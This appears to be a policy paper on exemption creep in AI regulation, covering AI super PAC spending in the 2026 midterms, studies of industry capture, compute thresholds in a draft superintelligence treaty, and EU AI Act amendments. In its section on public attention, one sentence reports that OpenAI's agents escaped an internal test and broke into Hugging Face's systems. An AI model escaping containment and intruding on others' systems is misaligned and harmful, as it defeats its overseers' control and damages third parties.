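AI firms and their investors have put far more into elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

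Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Meta had set up two super PACs of its own, one of which pledged "tens of millions" to candidates for state office. Meta's decision to act alone fits the pattern that Bombardini and Trebbi found in concentrated industries.

Most of this money has gone into general lobbying. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes the main dispute between the groups as whether a single national system should override state AI laws, a change that would affect every developer. Firms usually do better by seeking an exemption, but Congress has not passed a broad AI law, so there is little federal law to be exempt from. If it passes one, the firms will have reason to spend on exemptions instead. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that any such law needs 60 votes in the Senate,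 and its sponsors might have to offer exemptions to get them.

The effect of the election money is less clear. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary in June. He lost, although Public First had spent $15 million on his behalf. His defeat may make other legislators hesitate to sponsor strict laws. But Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

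Election spending doesn't always win a politician's agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. A company that depends on researchers whom rivals would gladly hire may be less free to use its wealth in politics than a coal company.

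### What studies of AI capture have found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, mostly from American research institutes and advocacy groups. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, where firms steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control over information in 9.

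Most of the experts worried that industry influence would make regulation too weak, and few mentioned rules that would keep out competitors. Some described firms trying to widen the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act and raise its compute thresholds, as the public choice account predicts. But most did not think American AI policy had been captured.

The counts show which methods experts thought of when given a list, and do not measure how well each method works. Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through referrals, approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and held the interviews before the firms' large increases in spending. Still, agenda-setting might well affect exemptions. If developers persuade officials early that a system with a human supervisor is harmless, nobody will need to lobby later for an exemption for such systems. Tran and colleagues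 found little sign of information capture in public comments on AI, but firms can also set an agenda through meetings and the press.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their results depend heavily on which articles they used. They took 25 at random from a collection that researchers had made while discussing capture, and the other 75 from Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second.

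Two researchers coded each article separately, then agreed on a final coding. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what AI can do or complaining publicly about unfair rules, fall well short of Carpenter's standard for capture.

Birhane and colleagues found evasion of existing law, including disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour rules, more often than any other category except attempts to shape public discussion. This suggests that wealth might also matter because a firm that can afford years of litigation may ignore or stretch a rule without asking for an exemption. The rule would then weaken through non-enforcement or avoision, with no official widening to observe.

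### Few firms can watch each other

An industry with few firms is easier for outsiders to follow. Every quarter, journalists report what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on lobbying, whereas nobody could keep track of all the companies that decide for themselves that a food ingredient is safe. But a disclosure that lists "AI safety oversight" doesn't show which definition the firm wanted changed.

Competitors are better placed to notice creep. Each of the twenty exempt software firms in the earlier example had too little at stake to pay for a campaign against a stronger rival. If exclusion were worth $150 million to each of four frontier developers, any one of them would pay for such a campaign. A few rich firms can therefore police an exemption's boundary in a way that many small firms can't.

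Frontier developers have reasons to oppose exemptions that favor their competitors. Some sell access to closed models, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An exemption for open-weight models would not help a closed developer and might strengthen its competitors. Whether developers may or must publish these parameters is now one of the main subjects of AI companies' lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Anthropic, which funded a campaign for stricter rules, might also object if a competitor were exempt from them.

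There is little direct evidence that they will act on these reasons. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more generally that the benefits of poorly designed limits on technology are concentrated among incumbents, which will help to write those limits. If so, the largest AI firms would want to end exemptions for smaller rivals.

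On the other side, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs billions of dollars.

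Rivalry probably slows exemptions that favour some firms over others, but it does little against those that suit all of them. If the regulator accepts that an employee reading the log in the evening counts as human direction, every developer can hire one, so none has a reason to object. A firm that objects to a rival's exemption may also ask for the same treatment, as the gas industry did during the fight over the Btu tax.

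### Attention and quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on subjects that voters ignore. His main evidence was a study of rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Officials rely on firms' expertise on these subjects, and no politician expects to win votes by opposing the firms. Business loses some of this advantage when voters start to pay attention.

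AI drew much more public attention in 2026. In June, Anthropic's models went offline and the company had to negotiate after the government imposed export controls on it, Axios reports. In July, according to Infobae, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By the November election, two thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, NDTV Profit reports.

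In Peltzman's terms, these events raised the opposition an official should expect for each step towards a wider exemption. The industry seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, where more people vote. A former adviser to President Biden told reporters that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. He works for an advocacy group that wants this to be true, but the networks' retreat supports his claim.

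However, voters may not be paying attention to exemptions. HR NEWS reports that they don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, and that the revolt against data centres has more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her bill may never hear that the definition of a narrow tool has changed. Still, general suspicion of AI gives a careful legislator more reason to worry that someone will notice the change.

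Public attention may also push firms towards exemptions. When voters want a strict law, a company that openly opposes it risks harming its reputation and alienating its employees. It can safely support the law and lobby over its definitions instead. A legislator who needs to be seen to act may be content with a law that only looks strict. I therefore expect high public attention to make exemptions rarer in the law as passed only if it lasts through the drafting, and to have less effect on later changes.

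On 29 September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the pact "morally binding". Public pressure had produced the promise, but each firm interprets it for itself and so decides what counts as safe, much as companies did under the food-ingredient exemption.

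### Users, customers and governments

Users of frontier AI products also gain from exemptions. There are hundreds of millions of them, and Olson would expect such a large group to stay unorganised. But companies can make users feel the loss when rules tighten. Birhane and colleagues cite research on AI companies that pressure regulators by withholding services from a jurisdiction. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared the approach to that of Uber, which disrupted the taxi commissions until they had to legalise it. If a regulator narrows the tool exemption and a popular product disappears, its users notice that day, while any accidents the change prevents go unnoticed. Users therefore make an exemption hard to narrow, even if few of them would ask for a wider one.

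Businesses that build on frontier models have mixed interests. A hospital software company wants medical uses exempt, but it would lose from an exemption that shifted duties from the developer of the underlying model to the developer's customers. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study named that shift as one possible result of capture. Some professions may want strict rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose income AI threatens and who might try to sway a regulator. Public evidence that customers have campaigned for their own exemptions is thin, and large developers may use customers to argue for what the developers want. Birhane and colleagues count recruiting small firms to oppose a policy as a mechanism of capture.

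Governments are the beneficiaries most likely to get what they want, because they write the rules. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments may also restrict a model for everyone else on security grounds, as the American government did in June, so they have reason to want exemptions only for themselves and their suppliers. But a supplier that builds a general system for a defence ministry could offer the same system to other customers, and will have good reason to ask for permission to sell it to them.

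### Frontier AI beside the four earlier exemptions

The table compares these features with the German, food, vehicle and whaling exemptions. The confidence ratings are judgements about direction, not size.

| Feature of frontier AI | Closest earlier case | Effect on creep | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's stake dwarfs the cost of lobbying | German heavy industry | More | Fairly high |
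| Few firms | Carmakers, Japan's whaling institute | Slightly more | Low |
| Firms disagree about regulation | None | Less, for exemptions that favour one firm | Moderate |
| High public attention | Germany from 2013 | Less, while it lasts | Moderate |
| Many users would lose a product | Buyers of light trucks | Harder to narrow | Moderate |
| Governments want the capability | Japan's whaling permits | More, for security uses | Fairly high |

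It is unclear whether the number of firms affects creep, because earlier exemptions widened whether they served one institute or nearly two thousand companies. The value of an exemption to each firm is a better guide, and an exemption could be worth far more to a frontier developer than the surcharge relief was to BASF. Given Kang's results, though, the firms' money will probably have less influence in Congress than in agencies.

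Open disagreement among the main beneficiaries is new. American carmakers asked for relief through a common association, and German manufacturers had little reason to oppose one another's discounts when households paid for them. No frontier developer can count on its competitors not to object, at least while Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future spend tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides.

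On balance, a few very rich firms probably make creep more likely, because the pressures towards it should last longer than the restraints. In five years the firms will still be rich and governments will still want the capability. But voters may have lost interest by then, and companies that disagree about regulation today may find an exemption that suits them all. Requests for relief from Germany's surcharge also grew again within a few years of the 2014 reform.

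## Do hard-to-define categories make creep more likely?

Exemptions have widened whether they were defined by vague words, as for food ingredients, or by numbers, as in Germany. A ban on superintelligence that exempted tools would probably need both words to describe the tools and a number to identify the forbidden systems.

### Why the lines are hard to draw

A pickup truck is good for a limited range of jobs, but the same frontier model can draft a contract for one customer and look for security holes in a bank's software for another. Whether it counts as a tool depends partly on what people do with it, which the developer can't fully know in advance. Some models may also be dangerous mainly in combination. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks secret data about biological weapons and a much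 weaker model that has such data. A regulator who examined them one at a time might exempt both.

Officials also can't tell from a system's design what it will be able to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would prefer to limit AI by its capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict these before training. Tests after training come too late to stop a banned system from being built. Their results also depend on how much computing time the system gets for each question. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, nearly all frontier developers have adopted the approach of OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, in which a model performs better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them. In the country that bans AI systems above a certain test score, a system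 might score 60 with a minute per question and 80 with an hour. If the ban starts at 70, the developer will want the tests to allow only a minute per question.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that applying a law only once a system shows dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Lawyers have not settled on a term for the most advanced AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that three existing terms are not synonyms: "dual-use foundation models" in an American executive order, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in EU law, and "frontier models" among researchers.

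### What the proposed bans contain

On 22 October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which they signed, asks that the prohibition stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement contains no threshold, test or list of exemptions.

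The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" such tasks. A system that beat every human at 60 tasks out of 100 would meet only the press release's definition. A developer could perhaps avoid the introduction's definition by leaving its system weak at ten or fifteen skills that its customers didn't need.

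Hardin describes the alternative as controllable tools that solve specific problems in "health, energy, education, and beyond". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the signatories, also included tools that strengthen national security. A short statement written to collect signatures doesn't need precise definitions, but legislators would have to supply them to turn it into law, and any industry could claim that "beyond" covers it.

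Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft instead limits training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

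| Training run | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approved techniques and the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" | May go above 10²⁴ FLOP if the treaty's technical body authorises them |

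The last row describes a vague exemption to a precise ban. The head of the technical body would decide what is safe. The draft also allows research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or robotics for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". A division of the technical body would interpret that phrase and could move the boundary at the request of researchers or organisations.

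Exemptions would also be easier to keep than tighter limits. An exemption would stand unless the United States or China, the two initial members of the treaty's executive council, vetoed it. By contrast, if the head of the technical body lowered a compute threshold in an emergency, the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. However, each country would have good reason to veto exemptions that mostly helped the other's companies. That may be a stronger check than a national regulator would face.

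### How vagueness helps the firms

A vague exemption makes loophole lobbying more effective, because a firm can get from one official's interpretation what would otherwise require an amendment. The official also has to decide what the words mean for each product, so each product in effect gets its own rule.

Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, model a regulator who sets a separate rule for each activity and believes what interested parties tell him. There are n parties with one risky activity each. A unit of extra care costs party i an amount cᵢ and produces a benefit of 1, which all n parties share equally. Lobbying has a fixed cost and a further cost that rises with the square of the effort. Unless the fixed cost is tiny or prohibitive, each party lobbies only on its own rule. The regulator then changes the care that he requires from party i by

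xᵢ = 1/n − cᵢ.

Suppose there are 100 developers and a unit of care costs 0.5. The regulator should require more care, because each unit is worth twice its cost. Instead he lowers the requirement by 0.49, because the developer that lobbies him bears the whole cost of care but receives only a hundredth of the benefit. The other 99 would gain so little from opposing the change that a fixed cost of 0.00002 is enough to deter them.

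If the regulator must set a single rule for all activities, a developer that lobbies for a laxer rule also gets less protection from everyone else, which moderates its lobbying. But a single rule will suit some activities badly, so Mahoney and Sanchirico do not always prefer it. They also assume a regulator more gullible than most real ones. Still, their reasoning suggests that rulings on individual tools will favour developers more than a threshold that applies to all tools.

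A vague definition also lets firms classify themselves. A developer can decide that its system is a tool, start selling it and wait for somebody to object, much as food companies do with new ingredients. If firms have no duty to register, officials may not know whom to ask. The AI Now Institute, a research group, points out that Walmart would be an AI company if the AI market included every company that builds AI for internal use.

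According to ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the top three developers have all retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. Those promises were not law, and the claim comes from a critic, but a developer that classified its own systems would face much the same commercial pressure to loosen its standards.

A regulator examining a system needs the developer's knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to rely on large developers' own research into their systems for the foreseeable future, even if strong regulation passes and independent auditing grows. The MIRI draft reduces this dependence by requiring developers to hand over their training code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP. An official with the code can check what the developer did but still can't predict what the system will be able to do.

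### When a vague line is the stricter one

Vagueness can also work against firms. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, as with a speed limit, whereas a court or agency sets a standard's content afterwards, as with a duty to drive carefully. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the amount of detail as separate from this timing. A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP is a rule, and "under human direction" is a standard until someone interprets it.

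A developer can design right up to the limit of a precise rule. It can train a model with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP and be sure that the ban doesn't apply. Under a vaguer standard, a court can hold that twenty narrow products running on one general model are a single general system. The judges in the whaling case similarly asked whether Japan's programme was reasonable for its stated scientific aims. A developer that can't predict such a ruling, and might have to close its business if it loses, may stay well away from the limit. A vague exemption would then be narrower in practice than a precise one.

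Officials and judges can also stretch a vague restriction to cover conduct that nobody meant to restrict. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill that would have placed duties on businesses that used AI for decisions affecting access to jobs, credit and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, vagueness is keeping some systems off the market.

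How strictly a standard applies depends largely on who interprets it and who can afford to bring a case. Japan lost the whaling case because Australia sued. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2024, the AI Now Institute explains, US courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A developer that loses before the regulator can therefore try again in court, and so can an advocacy group that thinks the regulator was too generous. Developers can pay for more lawsuits, so ambiguity probably helps them more often, unless the legislature expressly gives the agency the power to interpret the term.

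Vague wording matters less when unclear cases are decided against the firm. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft lets developers use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer with an unfamiliar technique has to wait for a decision. If a system counts as a tool until somebody objects, each unclear case widens the exemption unless somebody notices the system and pays to challenge it. Creep is therefore more likely when the wording is vague and firms classify their own systems.

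### The drift of a fixed compute threshold

A compute threshold avoids most arguments about definitions. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes.

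Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / 3ᵗ FLOP after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now and to a run that stays just within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the capability | Compute needed today to match a 10²⁴ run |
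|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

A system that the ban forbids today becomes legal after about two years and a month, even if no official changes the text and no firm lobbies. This is still exemption creep, because the system still has the abilities that prompted the ban.

Efficiency can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well. If the restriction slowed yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.5 times, the same system would stay illegal for nearly six years. Enforcement would then depend on officials' judgment of which research advances "general cognitive capabilities", a much vaguer test than a numerical limit.

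Developers also keep training larger models. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer that trains with 10²³ FLOP today would pass 10²⁴ in 17 to 20 months. If a law only requires large developers to report their models, this growth brings more and more models above a fixed threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a ban on training above the threshold, lawful training runs stop growing once they reach it, and only efficiency keeps improving.

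Both estimates date from 2024 and may describe the future poorly. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its compute when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the later stages once took about 1 percent of training compute, and that by 2025 observers estimated their share at 10 to 20 percent. The extra time a model spends answering a question does not count as training.

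Even the FLOP count leaves room for argument. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²³ FLOP on training a model and another 4 × 10²³ on running an older model to produce the training data. The total is above 10²⁴, but the MIRI draft counts computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the computation spent on the data might not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this question and others, such as whether to count a training run that failed and had to restart. The draft does prevent a developer from lowering its count by using less precise numbers.

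### Every update reopens the bargain

To keep the same capability out of reach, a regulator would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Each cut would hurt developers that train between the old limit and the new one, some of which have already built products there. They would have a strong reason to resist and the advantage of defending existing law. If the regulator had a 70 percent chance of making each yearly cut, it would have about a 17 percent chance of making five in a row. On average, one and a half of the five would fail, and each failure would leave the limit three times too high unless the regulator later made up for it.

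The growth of training runs gives lobbyists an argument in the other direction. As more models cross a reporting threshold, smaller developers can fairly complain that a rule meant for the frontier now covers them. After similar complaints about a California bill in 2024, legislators added a condition that a model must also have cost at least $100 million in compute to train, though the governor vetoed the bill. A regulator may therefore have good reasons to raise the reporting threshold and lower the threshold for dangerous systems in the same year, but developers are likely to mention only the case for raising the reporting threshold.

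A legislature could avoid yearly decisions by writing automatic cuts to the limit into the law, as some tax laws do with adjustments for inflation. Lobbyists would then argue about the rate. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 1.25 × 10²³ if halved each year and to 3.7 × 10²² if cut to a third each year, so the slower rate would allow training runs more than three times as large.

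### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate developers as companies, much as American law regulates many banks and insurers. In their sample text, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and expect the companies there to change much more slowly than their models.

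Regulating developers rather than individual models would remove several of the boundaries that firms can contest. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, or how much compute went into it. The law could also cover practices that rules about models don't reach, such as how a company protects its algorithms from theft. A covered developer would gain nothing by splitting a general model into twenty products, since its duties would apply to all of them. Widening the exemption would also be easier to notice, because if the legislature raised the threshold from $1 billion to $10 billion, journalists could name the companies that were no longer covered.

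The spending threshold, however, depends on a vague definition. Only work on models meant for "a wide range of intellectual tasks", with reasoning comparable to a typical human's or better, would count towards the $1 billion. A company that spent $1.3 billion could describe $400 million of it as work on narrow tools and fall below the threshold. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Their answer is convincing for the largest developers, which spend far more than $1 billion, but less so for a company just above the threshold.

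The capabilities that a spending threshold covers also change over time. If compute prices stay the same and the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that costs $1 billion to reach today will cost $37 million in three years. This matters little if the law aims to watch whoever is at the frontier, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intend, but a great deal if it aims to keep a particular capability from existing. They concede that dangerous abilities may spread to developers behind the frontier and that they have no very good answer for that case.

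Regulating by company therefore leaves fewer boundaries to contest when the law imposes duties such as disclosure, audits or security. A ban would still need a definition of the tool exemption, because a list of companies doesn't settle which systems they may build. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes another company-level scheme that the American executive branch is considering, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers and which a government agency would supervise. If the organisation also interpreted the tool exemption, the beneficiaries' own body would decide how wide it was, unless the agency kept that decision for itself.

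## What has happened to exemptions in AI law so far?

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and by July 2026 legislators had amended it, before its main duties for high-risk systems applied. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text and much of the negotiating record are public, so readers can compare what each side wanted with what it got.

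The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavier duties, such as risk management, on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate. Makers of most such products must comply with both the AI Act and the law covering the product. For products on a separate list, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and the Commission is meant to write AI requirements into the product laws instead. General-purpose models, which include frontier models, have their own chapter.

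### One sector of twelve

The most visible new exemption is for machinery, which legislators moved to the separate list. A company that puts AI into a factory robot will have to follow machinery law for that AI, while a company that puts AI into a toy will have to follow the AI Act as well as toy law.

This change may not free machinery makers from much. By 2 August 2028, when the Act's rules for other products start, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that match the Act's and give consistent protection. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council objects to its text, machinery makers will go without AI-specific duties that other manufacturers have. Whether the change counts as exemption creep therefore depends on the Commission's text.

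Parliament had wanted to go much further. Its March 2026 position would have moved every product law, including the one on medical devices, to the separate list, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese innovation institute. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over these products delayed it.

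According to Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), industry pressed hard for the full exemption but found little sympathy among most member states. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, then personally lobbied other governments and the Commission for it, against the wishes of his coalition partner. The Commission, which had firmly opposed the exemption, began to soften. After a round of talks failed, France and Italy sided with Germany. On 7 May the negotiators agreed to exempt only machinery, one of twelve sectors.

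Manufacturers and their allies argued that the sectors were already heavily regulated, so a second set of rules would add cost without adding safety. In Bradford's terms, the exemption is efficient if another law already provides the protection, because regulating the exempt firms under the AI Act then has almost no benefit. But existing product laws mostly lacked AI safeguards, as the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky pointed out in Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Caroli gave Soares the example of a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful. If toys had been removed from the Act, she said, nobody could have held the manufacturer to account until lawmakers updated the toy law.

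Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, accepted that companies struggle with overlapping rules but warned that moving AI into sector laws could delay standards and lead to deregulation. The final text reflects both concerns by exempting machinery on condition that the Commission copy the missing safeguards into machinery law.

### Safety components and mid-sized firms

The European Parliament and Council also changed the definition of a safety component, which affects how many systems bear the full duties. They thought the old definition was so unclear that it risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new one, a component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety do not count.

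On a hospital drug pump, for example, an AI system that stops the flow when the dose looks dangerous is a safety component, but one that only predicts when the pump will need refilling is not. A maker could try to exploit this by describing a safety system as a convenience. But legislators kept a second test, under which any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its maker intended. The refill predictor would count if nurses relied on it and a patient could go without the drug when it failed. Makers apply this test to their own systems first, so the effect of the new definition will depend on how often authorities check their conclusions.

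The other change extends relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. They may submit simplified technical documents, and for many breaches their maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. The exemption is partial because these firms still have the Act's duties. It resembles Britain's extension of its small-business presumption to medium-sized firms. The legislators wanted to spare growing firms a sudden jump in obligations, which is a reasonable aim, but firms will face the same jump when they outgrow the mid-cap category. According to IPN, Parliament had also wanted mid-caps to benefit from an article on simpler quality management. In the final text, that article covers only small and medium-sized enterprises.

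### How delay enlarges an exemption

Delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can exempt more of them, because systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Legislators moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in products.

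They also clarified that one unit sold before the start date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without following the high-risk rules. Caroli told Soares that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

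The size of the effect depends on how quickly companies replace their designs. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies launch 100 new types of hiring and similar systems a year and sell each one unchanged for five years, so 500 types are on the market at any time. The table shows how many of those 500 would be exempt.

| Date | Exempt with the original start date | Exempt with the new start date |
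|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 367 (73%) | 500 (100%) |
| December 2029 | 167 (33%) | 300 (60%) |
| December 2031 | 0 | 100 (20%) |
| December 2032 | 0 | 0 |

In this example the delay enlarges the exempt share for about five years, and the exemption then disappears without anyone repealing it. The exemption would last much longer if companies kept selling some designs for fifteen years. Software usually changes more often than that, but an update ends the exemption only if it significantly changes the design, and authorities will have to decide which updates meet that test.

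The dates also give companies reasons to change when they launch and redesign systems. Lagodinsky warned that the delay encourages them to launch the riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations. After the start date, companies have a reason not to redesign exempt systems, even to make them safer, because a significant redesign would bring them under the Act. A firm has a similar reason to stay small if growing would end its small-business exemption. How many companies will behave this way is unknown, and customers may prefer a system that complies.

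The official reason for the delay is convincing. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards that were not finished, and many countries had not set up the authorities to supervise them. Caroli, who is critical of the industry's wider demands, writes that the original date was widely considered unworkable for industry. But late standards justify only a postponement. In the same regulation, legislators gave makers of systems that generate text or images four extra months to start marking their output, after which old systems must comply like new ones. They could have set a later deadline for old high-risk systems too.

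They may have had good reasons not to, since rebuilding a finished product can cost far more than designing it to comply from the start. The exemption for old systems also dates from 2024, and moving the start date widened it without anyone having to propose that.

### What legislators refused or tightened

Under the EU AI Act, a company can avoid the high-risk duties for a system used in a sensitive field such as hiring if it decides for itself that the system poses no significant risk. It must still register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, which would have made the exemption much like the one for food ingredients, which companies can claim without notifying the regulator.

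Legislators kept the registration but removed two items from the form. The company must also write down its assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. The public will therefore learn that a company has exempted a system but may not learn its full reasoning. Researchers should still be able to count these decisions each year, which nobody has been able to do for food ingredients.

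The legislators also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed. One covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Caroli attributes the bans to the millions of sexual deepfakes that users made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, the previous winter. This case is close to Wilson's entrepreneurial politics.

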